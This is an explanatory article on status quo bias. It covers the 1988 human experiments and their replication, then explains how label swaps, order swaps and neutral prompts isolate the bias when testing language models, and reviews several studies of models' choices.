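# Status quo bias in language models: testing whether a model prefers the existing choice

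## Status quo bias and how it was first tested in people

Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is the existing one, when nothing about the option itself has changed. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, were the first to demonstrate it in controlled experiments, with students as subjects. Researchers have since tested language models for the same bias, taking their method and most of their vocabulary from the work on people. Some studies find that models strongly favour whatever the prompt describes as current, while others find a lean towards change or no effect.

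A woman who turns down a job offer shows status quo bias if her choice would change when the words "your current job" moved from one job to the other, with pay, location and prospects unchanged. She shows no bias if she turns it down because her present job pays better, since she would pick the same job if both were new offers. Words that mark an option as current, existing or already chosen are the status quo label. The label effect is how much the choice of an option changes when that label moves onto it. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) gives the example of an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and could now sell it for $200. He will neither sell a bottle nor buy another at that price, although the only difference between the two decisions is whether he already owns the bottle.

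Status quo bias is easily confused with default effects, inertia and omission bias. A default option takes effect if the chooser does nothing. It is often also the current option, but not always. For example, an employer may enrol new staff in a pension plan that none of them had before, and a tenant whose lease is ending will lose her current flat unless she signs again. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* (2023), a recommendation of a planned experiment, treats the two as separate influences. Inertia is the repetition of a choice, and people with steady tastes repeat their choices without any bias. Omission bias means judging harm from inaction more leniently than equal harm from action. Keeping what exists usually involves doing nothing, so omission bias and status quo bias tend to favour the same option, but Xiao,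 Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, cite evidence that they operate independently.

### The 1988 experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, more than three-quarters of them in the first year of an MBA. The students took 20 to 25 minutes to fill it in during class and were not paid. Each question described a decision and listed the possible choices.

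The first part had eight questions. Six had both a neutral version and status quo versions. A neutral version presents the same choice with no option marked as current or default. The other two questions had no neutral version, and their versions differed only in which arrangement was the current one. In one of the six, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must invest it. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a sum of money, so all four investments are new. In a status quo version, the great-uncle has left a portfolio, much of it already in shares of a moderate-risk company, and the student decides whether to change it. The student is also told that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant.

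Samuelson and Zeckhauser then labeled each option in turn as the existing one. A question with four options therefore had five versions, one neutral and four that each labeled a different option as the status quo. Moving the label while keeping everything else fixed is called a label swap, and it prevents an option's popularity from being mistaken for status quo bias. No student saw two versions of the same question, so the comparison is between groups of students. They also ran the questions with two and with three options.

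One question concerned a highway safety commission that divides a fixed budget between safer cars and safer roads. With four possible splits, Samuelson and Zeckhauser obtained these results:

| Split (cars–roads) | Chose it when it was current | Chose it in the neutral version | Chose it when another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52% (25 of 48) | 18% (5 of 28) | 16% (13 of 80) |
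| 60–40 | 37% (7 of 19) | 21% (6 of 28) | 6% (7 of 109) |
| 50–50 | 32% (12 of 37) | 21% (6 of 28) | 24% (22 of 91) |
| 30–70 | 54% (13 of 24) | 39% (11 of 28) | 28% (29 of 104) |

Students chose each split most often when it was the current one. Contrary to the expected order, a slightly larger share of students chose the even split when it was an alternative than in the neutral version, but the neutral group had 28 students, so a single answer moves its share by almost four points. In 46 of 66 comparisons across the six questions, an option was chosen most often as the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often as an alternative. The difference between the status quo and alternative positions was statistically significant in 31 of 54 cases, at the fairly lenient 10% level.

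Later studies often report such differences as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an answer in one condition divided by its odds in another. The odds of choosing the 70–30 split were 25 to 23 when it was current and 13 to 67 when it was not, an odds ratio of about 5.6. The ratio of the percentages who chose it is only 3.2, so readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of percentages will overestimate the effect.

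Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled their data and fitted two lines to them:

- share when the option is current = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share
- share when another option is current = 0.83 × neutral share

Their claims about strength of preference and number of options both rest on these lines. An option that 10% of people choose in the neutral version rises to about 25% when it becomes the status quo, whereas an option at 80% rises only to about 83%. So the bias is weaker where the preference is stronger, if an option's share in the neutral version is a fair measure of the group's preference for it. But the gap between the two lines is 17 points for every option, popular or not. The gap is constant because of the form of the model, in which the shares in any version must add up to 100% and the two lines must therefore have the same slope.

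The often-repeated finding that more options mean more bias is also indirect. It is an inference from a fitted line, and no direct comparison in the first part of the questionnaire established it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested whether two, three and four options needed separate lines and found no significant difference. But each option starts from a smaller share when there are more of them, so the same line implies a larger relative gain for the status quo. With two equally popular options, the status quo takes about 59% on this line instead of 50%, and with four it takes 38.5% instead of 25%.

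The layout was also flawed because the status quo option always came first in the list. Samuelson and Zeckhauser put it there so that students would see clearly which option it was. Position bias, choosing an option because of its place in the list or the letter attached to it, could therefore have added to the result. They found no effect from the order of options in the neutral versions or from the order of the alternatives in the others.

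### When the status quo is one's own choice

In the second part of the questionnaire, each student's own first choice became the status quo. The students played managers at a small airline and decided how many aircraft to lease for the coming year. After handing in that sheet, they decided again for the following year. One group received a good economic forecast and then a bad one, and the other group received them in reverse order. Changing the lease between the two years cost nothing.

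In the simplest version, 79% of one group and 86% of the other kept their first choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser warn that such inertia "is not itself evidence of status quo bias", because some students may have wanted the same fleet in any economy. Their test compares students who face the same forecast, some of whom have already chosen a fleet and some of whom have not. If people stick with earlier choices, those who face bad times after good ones should lease larger fleets than those who face bad times at the start.

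The results were mixed. In the simplest version, the differences were in the direction status quo bias predicts but well within chance. In another version, they were in the opposite direction, also within chance, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute to an advertising option that students liked in good and bad times alike. The last version they designed gave the clearest support. When the first-year forecast was good, 87% of students chose a large fleet, compared with 66% of those who got a good forecast after a bad year. When the forecast was bad, 62% chose a large fleet at the start and 79% did so after a good year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede in a note that there is another possible explanation, since a student might reasonably trust a good forecast less after a bad year. They had tried to prevent that by telling students that the first forecast had proved accurate.

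### The replication, and a test with real money

Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questions in two experiments with 311 and 316 American online workers. They preregistered both experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They also randomised the order of the options, so the status quo no longer always came first, and required participants to identify the status quo correctly before answering.

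The bias appeared again for the safety budget, the investments and a choice between college jobs. The budget result was consistent, as every split was chosen more often as the status quo than as an alternative, with odds ratios of at least 2.47 in the first experiment and 2.78 in the second. The bias was mostly absent from a question about the colour of a new car, where no colour showed a significant effect in both experiments. Xiao and colleagues used only the four-option versions and left out the airline question, so they did not test the effect of the number of options or of a person's own earlier choices. They also estimate that the original tests had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported, which makes the uneven 1988 results less surprising.

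All of these choices were hypothetical, but Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, used lotteries that paid out a few pounds. Each participant made a single choice. The two main lotteries had the same expected value, but one was riskier, with a larger top prize and a smaller chance of winning it. When nobody held a lottery beforehand, 66% chose the safer one. Another group first received a card for the riskier lottery in an envelope, and 61% of them kept it (the paper's text rounds this to two thirds).

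The two groups in this apparent reversal chose from different menus. The group with the envelope could also choose a third lottery, which was dominated, meaning that the safer lottery was at least as good in every respect and better in some. Another group saw the same three lotteries with no default, and 45% of them chose the riskier one. The like-for-like rise is therefore from 45% to 61%, considerably smaller than the apparent rise from 34%. The matching fall in choices of the safer lottery, from 54% to 37%, is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou also never made the safer lottery the default, so the experiment lacks the label swap of the 1988 design.

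### Why people might do it

Economists and psychologists have offered many explanations, and four of them recur.

- **Loss aversion:** people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so what they would give up by switching counts for more than what they would get.
- **Regret:** people expect to feel worse about a bad outcome that follows from a new action than about the same outcome after doing nothing.
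- **Switching cost:** a change takes money, time or effort, which may exceed the benefit of the better option.
- **Uncertainty:** people know the existing option and have to guess about the others, or pay to find out.

Switching costs and uncertainty can make it rational to keep the existing choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that neither explains their results, because their questions excluded such costs or left no room for them, and because rewording several questions to play the costs down further made no significant difference. They concede that in the budget question a student might keep the current split on the assumption that someone had chosen it for good reason. The replication by Xiao and colleagues gives the rational explanation some more support. The bias did not appear when the choice was whether to change the colour of a car not yet collected, which involves no switching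 cost or uncertainty. But people also tend to know which colours they like, which would weaken the bias on almost any account, and the replication had no measurements that could separate these two explanations.

### What differs when a language model chooses

Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, used a chatbot to present three of the 1988 scenarios to 756 people. Participants who had just done a simple task gave answers consistent with earlier findings in two of the three scenarios. Testing a model changes the experiment in several practical ways, because the researcher writes the scenario and its options into a prompt and the model chooses instead of a person.

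One difference between testing people and testing models is memory. A person who had seen the neutral version of a question would remember it, which is why Samuelson and Zeckhauser needed separate groups of students. With a model, a researcher can send each version as an independent call, a fresh request with no memory of earlier answers. The same model can therefore answer every version, and answer each again after an order swap, which reverses the order in which the options are listed. However, repeated calls to one model do not replace a sample of different people. A thousand answers to one question show precisely how one model responds to one wording, but give little evidence of how it would respond to another scenario.

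Sampling temperature also affects the measured bias. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program then draws one. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's probabilities, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token. Suppose the status quo label raises the probability of one of two options from 55% to 65%. At temperature 1, repeated calls will show a rise of about ten points. At temperature 0, the model picks that option every time with or without the label, which hides the effect. If the label instead raises the probability from 45% to 55%, the model at temperature 0 goes from never picking the option to always picking it.

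If the software gives access to the model's probabilities, a researcher can read off those for "A" and "B" directly instead of drawing an answer. This is more exact for a model that answers with a single letter. It works less well for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning before it. Reading the answer as text works for any model, but the researcher has to decide what to do with refusals and with answers that choose nothing. If the prompt proposes a change and asks for approval, a tendency to say "yes" or "no" whatever the question proposes (a yes–no bias) can look like a preference for change or for the status quo.

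Finally, the answer has no real consequences. This was also true for the students in 1988, but they had jobs and savings outside the classroom and may have brought habits from real decisions with them. A model in a fresh call has no portfolio to lose and no switching costs. The four explanations for the bias in people therefore do not apply directly, although a model may have learned the pattern from text written by people to whom they did apply, or may treat the existing option as a sign that somebody had reasons for it.

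## How label swaps, order swaps and a neutral condition isolate the effect

A model that picks the current supplier may be following the status quo label, but it may also rate that supplier higher or pick whichever option comes first. One prompt cannot separate these causes, because all of them can affect the answer. Testers therefore write several versions of the same choice, changing one thing at a time.

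### Six versions of one choice

With two options, A and B, the full design has six versions. The status quo label goes on A, on B or on neither, and for each of these the tester writes one prompt with A first and one with B first. The descriptions of A and B stay the same, word for word. The tester sends every version many times as independent calls and counts how often the model chooses A. An invented model might choose A this often:

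| | A comes first | A comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Label on A | 85% | 65% |
| No label (neutral) | 70% | 50% |
| Label on B | 55% | 35% |

Within each column the order is fixed, and moving the label from B to A raises A's share by 30 points, which is the label effect. The position bias is the 20 points A gains by coming first within a row, where the label is fixed. The neutral row averages 60%, which is the model's preference for A when neither option is labeled as current and the effect of order is averaged out.

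A tester who runs only two prompts and always lists the current option first compares 85% with 35% and reports a status quo bias of 50 points. Position accounts for 20 of those points, but the tester cannot work that out from the two numbers. Another tester, who always lists the current option last, compares 65% with 55% and reports a bias of 10 points for the same model and the same label. If the label effect were only 10 points and the position bias still 20, the first layout would give 30 points in favour of the status quo and the second would give 10 points in favour of change, so two research groups using different layouts could publish opposite conclusions about the same model.

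In the extreme case, a model always picks the first option, regardless of content or label. If the test always lists the current option first, this model chooses A every time A is current and never when B is current, which looks like complete status quo bias. In the six-version design its label effect is zero, because A's share is 100% in every row of the left column, where A is listed first, and 0% in every row of the right column, where B is listed first.

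If the prompt marks the options with numbers or letters, these should stay in place when the options swap positions. Otherwise the same option will be numbered 1 in every version, and a model that favors "1" will seem to prefer that option.

Some testers, like Xiao and colleagues in their replication, randomize the order of the options instead of deliberately running both orders. In the invented example, random ordering gives A an average of 75% with the label on A and 45% with the label on B, so the label effect is again 30 points. Position bias cancels out in the average because it helps A as often as it hurts A. But the tester can measure that bias only if the software records the order of each call. Without that record, the model that always picks the first option looks the same as a model that weighed A and B and found them equal, because both choose A about half the time in every condition.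 Running each order equally often takes no more calls than random ordering, and it keeps one order from coming up more often by chance.

### What the neutral condition adds

A tester can measure the label effect without any neutral prompts, by comparing the label on A with the label on B. The neutral condition supplies the baseline, and with it the tester can see whether the label does as much for one option as for the other. Here are three invented models, with A's share averaged over both orders:

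| | Label on A | Neutral | Label on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 50% | 45% |
| Model 3 | 75% | 40% | 45% |

All three models have a label effect of 30 points, so a tester who ran only the labelled prompts would describe them in the same way. In Model 1, the label adds 15 points to either option compared with the neutral condition. In Model 2, it adds 25 points to A and only 5 to B, which might happen if the prompt makes A more believable than B as the existing choice. Model 3 is odder because it chooses A more often when B has the label than when neither option does. Perhaps A is the cautious option, and any mention of an existing arrangement moves the model towards caution.

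Two questions in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire had no neutral version. In one of them, students played a water commissioner dividing a reserve between a town and its farmers during a drought. Samuelson and Zeckhauser varied how much the previous commissioner had given the town. When the earlier figure was 100,000 acre-feet, students gave the town 153,000 on average, and when it was 300,000, they gave 200,000. So raising the status quo by 200,000 raised the average allocation by 47,000, about a quarter as much. But nobody can tell from these data what students would have given with no earlier figure, or whether the low figure pulled them down more than the high one pulled them up.

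With only two options, the neutral condition cannot distinguish a preference for the current option from an aversion to the new one. Both produce the same numbers, because every answer that one option gains, the other loses. With three or more options, a tester can at least see which alternatives the model chooses less often.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the status quo versions directly with the neutral version, a comparison the 1988 paper had not tested for significance. In each of their two experiments, three of the four budget splits passed this test, which they call the stricter one, and a different split failed each time. The test is harder to pass partly because the difference to be detected is smaller. In the invented six-version example, the difference between neutral and labelled is 15 points, while the full swap produces a difference of 30. Detecting a difference half as large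 takes about four times as many answers.

A neutral prompt must also differ from the others only in the label. The budget question as Xiao and colleagues ran it changes more than that. Its neutral version offers to "allocate 70% to auto safety and 30% to highway safety". When that split is current, the same option becomes "maintain present budget amounts for the programs", and the other options turn into increases and decreases. Some of the difference between groups could therefore come from reading about changes rather than amounts. A tester of language models can avoid this problem by adding a sentence identifying the current option and leaving the list of options unchanged. The labelled option still gets one more mention than its rival, so a careful tester might add a control prompt that gives it an extra mention without making it current, for example by saying that its brochure arrived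 first.

### Ceilings, and the same design as an equation

Percentage points are a poor measure of the label's strength when one option is much better than the other. Suppose the label doubles the odds that the model chooses whichever option carries it. If the model is evenly split in the neutral condition, it chooses A 67% of the time with the label on A and 33% with the label on B, a label effect of about 33 points. If it already chooses A 95% of the time in the neutral condition, the same doubling gives about 97% and 90%, a label effect of only 7 points, because A's share has little room to rise above 95%. This ceiling also makes the label's effect look asymmetric, since the label adds about 2 points to A's share when it is on A and subtracts more than 4 when it is on B.

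For this reason testers often look for choices on which the model is nearly undecided, for instance by changing a price until they find the point at which it switches. They can also analyse odds instead of percentages. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede in a note that their straight-line model ignores the limits of 0 and 100%, and they mention a logit analysis as the alternative. In a logit (or logistic) model the six-version design becomes a single equation:

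ln(q / (1 − q)) = c + sL + pF + xLF

Here q is the probability that the model chooses A. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when the model is evenly split. The terms on the right are:

- **c**, content: how far the descriptions alone favour A.
- **s**, label: L is 1 with the label on A, −1 with the label on B, and 0 in the neutral condition.
- **p**, position: F is 1 when A comes first and −1 when A comes second.
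- **x**, interaction: how much the label's effect depends on the order.

Fitting the equation to the four labelled cells of the invented example gives c = 0.48, s = 0.69, p = 0.48 and x = 0.07. A label swap changes L from −1 to 1, which adds 2s, or 1.39, to the log odds and so multiplies the odds of choosing A by 4. An order swap multiplies them by about 2.6. For the neutral condition, the equation predicts that the model chooses A 72% of the time when A is first and 50% when A is second, close to the example's 70% and 50%. A large error here would mean that the label does not help both options equally, so the tester would replace s with separate terms for a label on A and a label on B.

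If the current option always comes first, L and F in the equation are always equal. Both are 1 when A is current and −1 when B is. The difference between the two prompts is therefore 2(s + p), and collecting more data cannot separate s from p, because the test never changes L without also changing F.

The interaction term in this fit is slightly above zero, even though the label adds exactly 30 points in each column. Moving from 55% to 85% with A first multiplies the odds by 4.6, while moving from 35% to 65% with A second multiplies them by 3.4. Whether label and order interact can therefore depend on the scale, so a paper that reports an interaction should specify the scale.

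Some interactions between label and order are large on any scale. A model might choose by position only when it has no other basis for choosing. Suppose that in the neutral condition it chooses A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. In either order, it chooses A 90% of the time with the label on A and 30% with the label on B. Its position bias is then 20 points without a label and zero with one. A tester who always lists the current option first finds the correct gap of 60 points, but subtracting the neutral condition's position bias would incorrectly reduce it to 40. The opposite pattern is just as possible, where the label has a larger effect when its option comes first.

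Samuelson and Zeckhauser found no order effects elsewhere in their 1988 questionnaire, but they never moved the status quo option itself, so they could not detect an advantage that arises only when an option is both current and listed first. The randomised replication largely settles this question for people, but a tester still has to try each combination of label and position on a language model.

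The logistic equation cannot describe a model that always picks the first option, because the log odds are infinite when the choice rate is 0% or 100%. The same problem occurs with a single scenario at temperature 0, so the tester then has to pool many scenarios or read the token probabilities.

### Repeated calls and varied scenarios

With 100 calls in each of the four labelled cells of the invented example, the 30-point label effect has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 1,000 calls per cell, the margin falls to about 3 points, but the estimate still applies only to this one scenario.

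Suppose a model's true label effect varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, so it might be 10 points in one and 50 in another. With ten scenarios, the standard error of the average effect is at least 6 points, however many calls the tester makes in each. With a hundred scenarios, that minimum falls to 2. On a fixed budget, a tester who already has a few dozen calls per cell will usually learn more from adding scenarios. But a tester who runs each scenario only once, at a temperature above 0, can't tell whether a particular scenario has a strong label effect or the result was due to chance.

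Benchmarks that cover several biases have moved towards more varied scenarios. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which covers 30 biases, builds its tests from pairs of control and treatment templates and fills their gaps with different details. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) averages about 150 scenarios for each combination of conditions to get a stable estimate. In its status quo scenarios, the model chooses among three answers that differ in how strongly they express the bias, and the best answer is the one with the highest expected value. This measures how often a model keeps something it should give up, whereas a label swap measures whether the word "current" changed the choice. A model that is poor at working out expected values could do badly on these scenarios even if the label had no effect on it.

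The wording of a prompt can also affect how much bias a model shows, as well as its subject. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on 220 scenarios written by psychologists, with many variations of each prompt. The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, and more specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%. These figures cover a range of biases, not just status quo bias, but they are still a good reason not to rely on one phrasing, since sparse prompts could produce a different result from detailed ones.

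### An admissions test whose label carries information

*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu, Alessa and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and widely copied set of tests that put models in the role of college admissions officers. Its results are mainly of historical interest because it tested models available in 2024, but the scenario has remained in use. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) adapted the data to test four biases, including status quo bias. Its status quo condition uses words such as "previously worked with you" to present an applicant as the default option.

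Describing an applicant as the admissions officer's former colleague is a poor status quo label for two reasons. First, nobody holds the place yet, so no applicant is the existing choice, and an officer who picks a former colleague is making a new decision in favour of someone familiar. Second, the label is evidence about the applicant. It suggests that the officer has seen this person's work, and the prompt would presumably have mentioned it if the work had been bad. A sensible officer might well prefer the known applicant for that reason.

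The phrase "previously worked with you" is also a good sign about the applicant, and none of the six versions can separate the effect of that information from status quo bias. Moving the phrase to the other applicant, reversing the list and adding a neutral prompt without the phrase will accurately measure how much the phrase changes the model's choices, but the information moves with the phrase. If the label effect were 30 points, all, some or none of it could be a reasonable response to that information. The tester would need a label that carries no information about merit. For example, the tester could state in the prompt that a clerk drew one applicant's name at random and entered it provisionally, and that changing the entry has no downside. A second control might state that the applicant had previously worked with a different professor at the college, which keeps most of the evidence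 but removes the personal tie.

### A yes–no test of gpt-4o-mini

Goel (2026) also based a small study on the admissions tests. *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* tested five biases at temperature 0, using only gpt-4o-mini, a compact OpenAI model from 2024. The article appeared in a journal for school students. It deserves a close look because it prints its prompts and full counts and tests order separately on the same material.

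For the status quo test, Goel used 50 pairs of subscriptions and similar products. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the pairs, and people checked them. The two products in a pair were meant to be about equally good. The cheaper one cost about 95% as much as the other, and the more expensive one had an extra feature. One pair was a music service built around algorithmic playlists for $11.50 a month and another built around human curation for $10.99.

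In the prompt, the model was a consumer who had to pick one of the subscriptions and answer with a single word, yes or no. The prompt then read: "You currently use {Option A}. Do you want to switch to {Option B}?" A second prompt swapped the two products. Each prompt ran once, in a new chat.

When A was the current product, the model answered "yes" to switching for 8 of the 50 pairs, so it kept A in 84% of cases. When B was current, it answered "yes" for 17 pairs, so it chose A in 34%. The apparent label effect is the difference, 50 percentage points. The model kept the current product both times in 26 pairs and switched both times in one. In the other 23 pairs, it chose the same product regardless of which was current, A in 16 and B in 7. Goel used McNemar's test to compare the 26 pairs with the one pair and found that chance would very rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.000004).

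Goel concludes that the status quo effect has "extremely high" statistical support. The test shows that the two prompts led to different choices, but not why, because the design has a label swap and no order swap. The current product always comes first in the prompt, and the answer "no" always keeps it. When the label moves from A to B, A also moves from first to second place, and the word that selects A changes from "no" to "yes". The 50-point difference is the combined effect of these three changes.

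Goel's separate test of order shows that one of these causes could be large. On the same 50 pairs, with no product marked as current, the model had to choose between two numbered options:

| Test on the same 50 pairs | Chose A when A came first | Chose A when A came second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order test, no label | 80% | 44% | 36 points |
| Status quo test, current product first | 84% | 34% | 50 points |

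By subtraction, the label accounts for 14 points. Compared with the order test, labeling A as current raised A's share by 4 points (two pairs), and labeling B as current lowered A's share by 10 points (five pairs). On this reading, most of the reported bias is position bias.

The subtraction is also unreliable because the two tests asked for different kinds of answer. The order test asked for a number from a list and the status quo test asked for a yes or no, and a model may favour "1" in a list without favouring the first product named in a sentence. Position bias may also shrink once a label is present, as in the interaction described above, in which case the label effect would be larger than 14 points. Or the model may lean towards "no" when someone proposes a switch, in which case the label effect would be smaller. In Goel's hiring test, the same model answered "yes" to 54 of 100 prompts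 about interviewing a candidate, so it does not refuse every proposal, but this is little evidence of how it answers questions about switching. The data are therefore consistent with either a strong or a weak label effect.

Two other choices affect how well the 50-point figure would generalize. The pairs were close calls by design, and at temperature 0 a small influence can reverse the model's answer on such a pair. The figure is a share of pairs, so a test with clearly unequal products would probably give a smaller one. The 50 pairs provide some variety, but all are consumer products in one prompt template. Goel acknowledges that the results hold for one model at one temperature, but the article's list of limitations omits the fixed order and the fixed meaning of "no".

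The order test already supplies the two neutral cells of the six-version design, in which the model chose A 80% of the time when A was listed first and 44% when it was listed second. Goel could have filled the other four cells with 200 more calls by adding a sentence to those list prompts saying which product the consumer currently used, and running this for each product in each order. This would also have removed the yes–no question.

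## The view that models favour the existing option

Three kinds of experiment support the view that models favour the existing option. Economists put the 1988 budget question to simulated survey respondents, climate researchers asked models whether to adopt or repeal policies, and other groups gave models games and shopping tasks in which one option was recommended or preselected. In all three, models on average chose an option more when it was presented as existing, recommended or preselected, and the increase was often large. However, one large benchmark found that models leaned towards change.

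### The safety budget with simulated respondents

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave the 1988 question about dividing a safety budget between cars and highways to five models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek). They use models as stand-ins for people, mainly so that researchers can try out experiments cheaply before running them on humans, so they did not ask for the models' own views. Each prompt assigned the model one of twelve beliefs about the importance of car and highway safety and made it either a car owner or a non-owner, which gave 24 simulated respondents. The study therefore leaves open whether the answers reveal anything about the models' own preferences.

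Every respondent answered four versions of the question, each in an independent call and with a different split as the current one. Horton and colleagues ran the question repeatedly at temperature 1 and collected 6,999 usable choices, an average of about 1,400 per model.

They analysed these choices with a conditional logit model, which extends the logistic equation for two options to a choice among four. Each split has a score:

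score = a × (percentage of the budget for cars) + b × S

S is 1 if the split is the current one and 0 otherwise. The probability of choosing a split is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four splits. The coefficient a measures a taste for spending on cars, and b measures the effect of the status quo label. The label multiplies the odds of choosing a split over any one of the others by e to the power of b, so it has no effect if b is zero.

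The second column of this table gives the published values of b. The other columns are calculated from those values, assuming that without a label the four splits would be equally attractive and each would get 25%.

| Model | b | Odds multiplied by | Share when the split is current | Share when another split is current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 2.5 | 46% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.911 | 2.5 | 45% | 18% |
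| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 2.1 | 42% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.703 | 2.0 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 1.4 | 31% | 23% |

All five coefficients are positive and well outside the range of chance. Even GPT-4o's is more than five times its standard error. In 1988, 57 of the 128 students (45%) who saw a status quo version of this question kept the current split. The rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are almost exactly the same as the students', while GPT-4o's is much closer to the 25% expected without bias.

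The label had this effect even though the prompt gave each respondent a belief to act on. A respondent who thinks highway safety matters more has the same reason to prefer certain splits whichever split is the current one. The table may understate the effect on respondents without firm views. The equation has no term for the assigned beliefs, so it averages over respondents who would pick the same split whatever the label and respondents who were close to undecided. Such averaging usually pulls a logit coefficient towards zero.

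The smaller effect in GPT-4o depends partly on the measure. Horton and colleagues also fitted a version of the equation that replaces the label with a split's distance from the current one, in percentage points. A negative coefficient means that a model avoids large changes. It was −0.040 for GPT-4, −0.023 for GPT-4o and −0.020 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so GPT-4o is no longer the least biased model on this measure. For GPT-4o, a split 20 points away from the current one has odds about 37% lower than the current split, other things equal. Plausibly, GPT-4o often leaves the exact current split but tends to choose one nearby. A test that counts only whether the model kept the current option would miss much of this tendency.

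A more basic worry is that the models are reproducing a result they read in the 1988 article or in one of the many textbooks that retell it. Horton and colleagues discuss memorisation and checked for it in another experiment, on whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write new versions. Some of these were designed to overturn the original pattern, but it largely held. The researchers describe no such check for the safety budget. However, they also ran well-known games about sharing money, and models without an assigned character chose quite differently from the human players, even though the models had almost certainly seen these games in training. Having read a famous paper is therefore not enough to make a model copy its results, but it may have helped here.

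The layout improves on the 1988 original, which always put the current split first. The example that Horton and colleagues quote lists the splits by their share for cars, with the current one second. If they kept that order throughout, each split stayed in place when the label moved, so position bias cannot explain the label effect. The wording is more of a problem, because it presents the alternatives as cuts and increases, as the replication by Xiao and colleagues did. A model that tends to avoid recommending cuts to safety spending would also keep the current budget.

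The first draft of the paper, from 2023, used versions of GPT-3. Those results are now in an appendix, and Horton and colleagues describe the models as woefully out of date. The remaining result covers five later models on one question about one budget.

### Climate policies presented as new and as existing

Wynes and colleagues (2026) published *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* in Environmental Research Communications. According to Anthropocene Magazine, they wrote 7,548 queries and sent 54,888 prompts, which works out at about seven models per query. Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يؤثر في قراراتك.. دراسة تكشف انحيازا خفيا*, which relays the announcement by the University of Waterloo in Canada, reports a total of eleven models, with at least six answering each question.

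Some of the queries were about policies that cut greenhouse gas emissions but harmed something else, such as biodiversity, animal welfare, equality or consumers' freedom of choice. Wynes and colleagues wrote several versions of each query, so that every policy option was the status quo in at least one version. In one version, the model had to decide whether to adopt a new policy that would reduce emissions but harm a threatened species. In another, a policy with the same benefit and harm already existed, and the model had to decide whether to repeal it.

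An adviser who thinks the lower emissions are worth the harm to the species should recommend adopting the policy in the first version and oppose repealing it in the second. An adviser who thinks the harm is too great should do the opposite in both. However a model weighs the two effects, it should therefore favour the policy equally often in both versions, unless its answers depend on whether the policy already exists.

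Sky News Arabia reports that models agreed with going ahead in 70% of cases when a plan already existed and in 34% when the plan or policy was new. According to Anthropocene Magazine, the models, including the most recent ones, leaned towards the current course whether it was good or bad for the climate. A preference for or against climate policies cannot explain this. Models that liked climate policies would defend existing ones, but they would also recommend new ones and be willing to repeal policies that raise emissions. Models that disliked climate policies would do the reverse. The result fits only a lean towards whatever is in force or a lean towards one of the two answers. A lean towards "no" could produce it because, in the versions described above, answering "no" always leaves things as they are. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports such a lean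 in a separate study of moral dilemmas.

The number that most press accounts lead with is 7.5. Anthropocene Magazine describes models as, on average, "7.5 times more likely" to advise keeping the current policy than changing it. A Russian report, *Учёные обнаружили у ИИ склонность держаться за статус-кво. Даже в климатических решениях* (2026), words the same figure as odds, and attributes the 70% and 34% to one policy scenario instead of the policy questions in general. Those two percentages can be compared in two ways:

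- **Ratio of percentages:** 70 / 34 = 2.1
- **Odds ratio:** (70 / 30) / (34 / 66) = 4.5

If 7.5 were a ratio of percentages for these questions, models would have had to favour existing policies 255% of the time, which is impossible. An odds ratio of 7.5 is possible, since it would raise 34% to 79%. The Russian wording is therefore more plausible, but 7.5 is still well above 4.5.

The gap could have arisen without an error, because odds ratios shrink when one averages over questions that differ in how popular the policy is. For example, suppose two invented questions each have an odds ratio of 7.5. In one, models favour the policy 11% of the time when it is new and 48% when it exists. In the other, the figures are 57% and 91%. The averages are 34% and about 70%, which match the reported figures. An analysis that compares versions of the same question would give an odds ratio of 7.5, but one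 that compares only the overall percentages would give about 4.5. Alternatively, the 7.5 and the two percentages may describe different sets of questions. In either case, "twice as often" describes the change in recommendations better than "7.5 times more likely", which suggests something like a jump from 10% to 75%.

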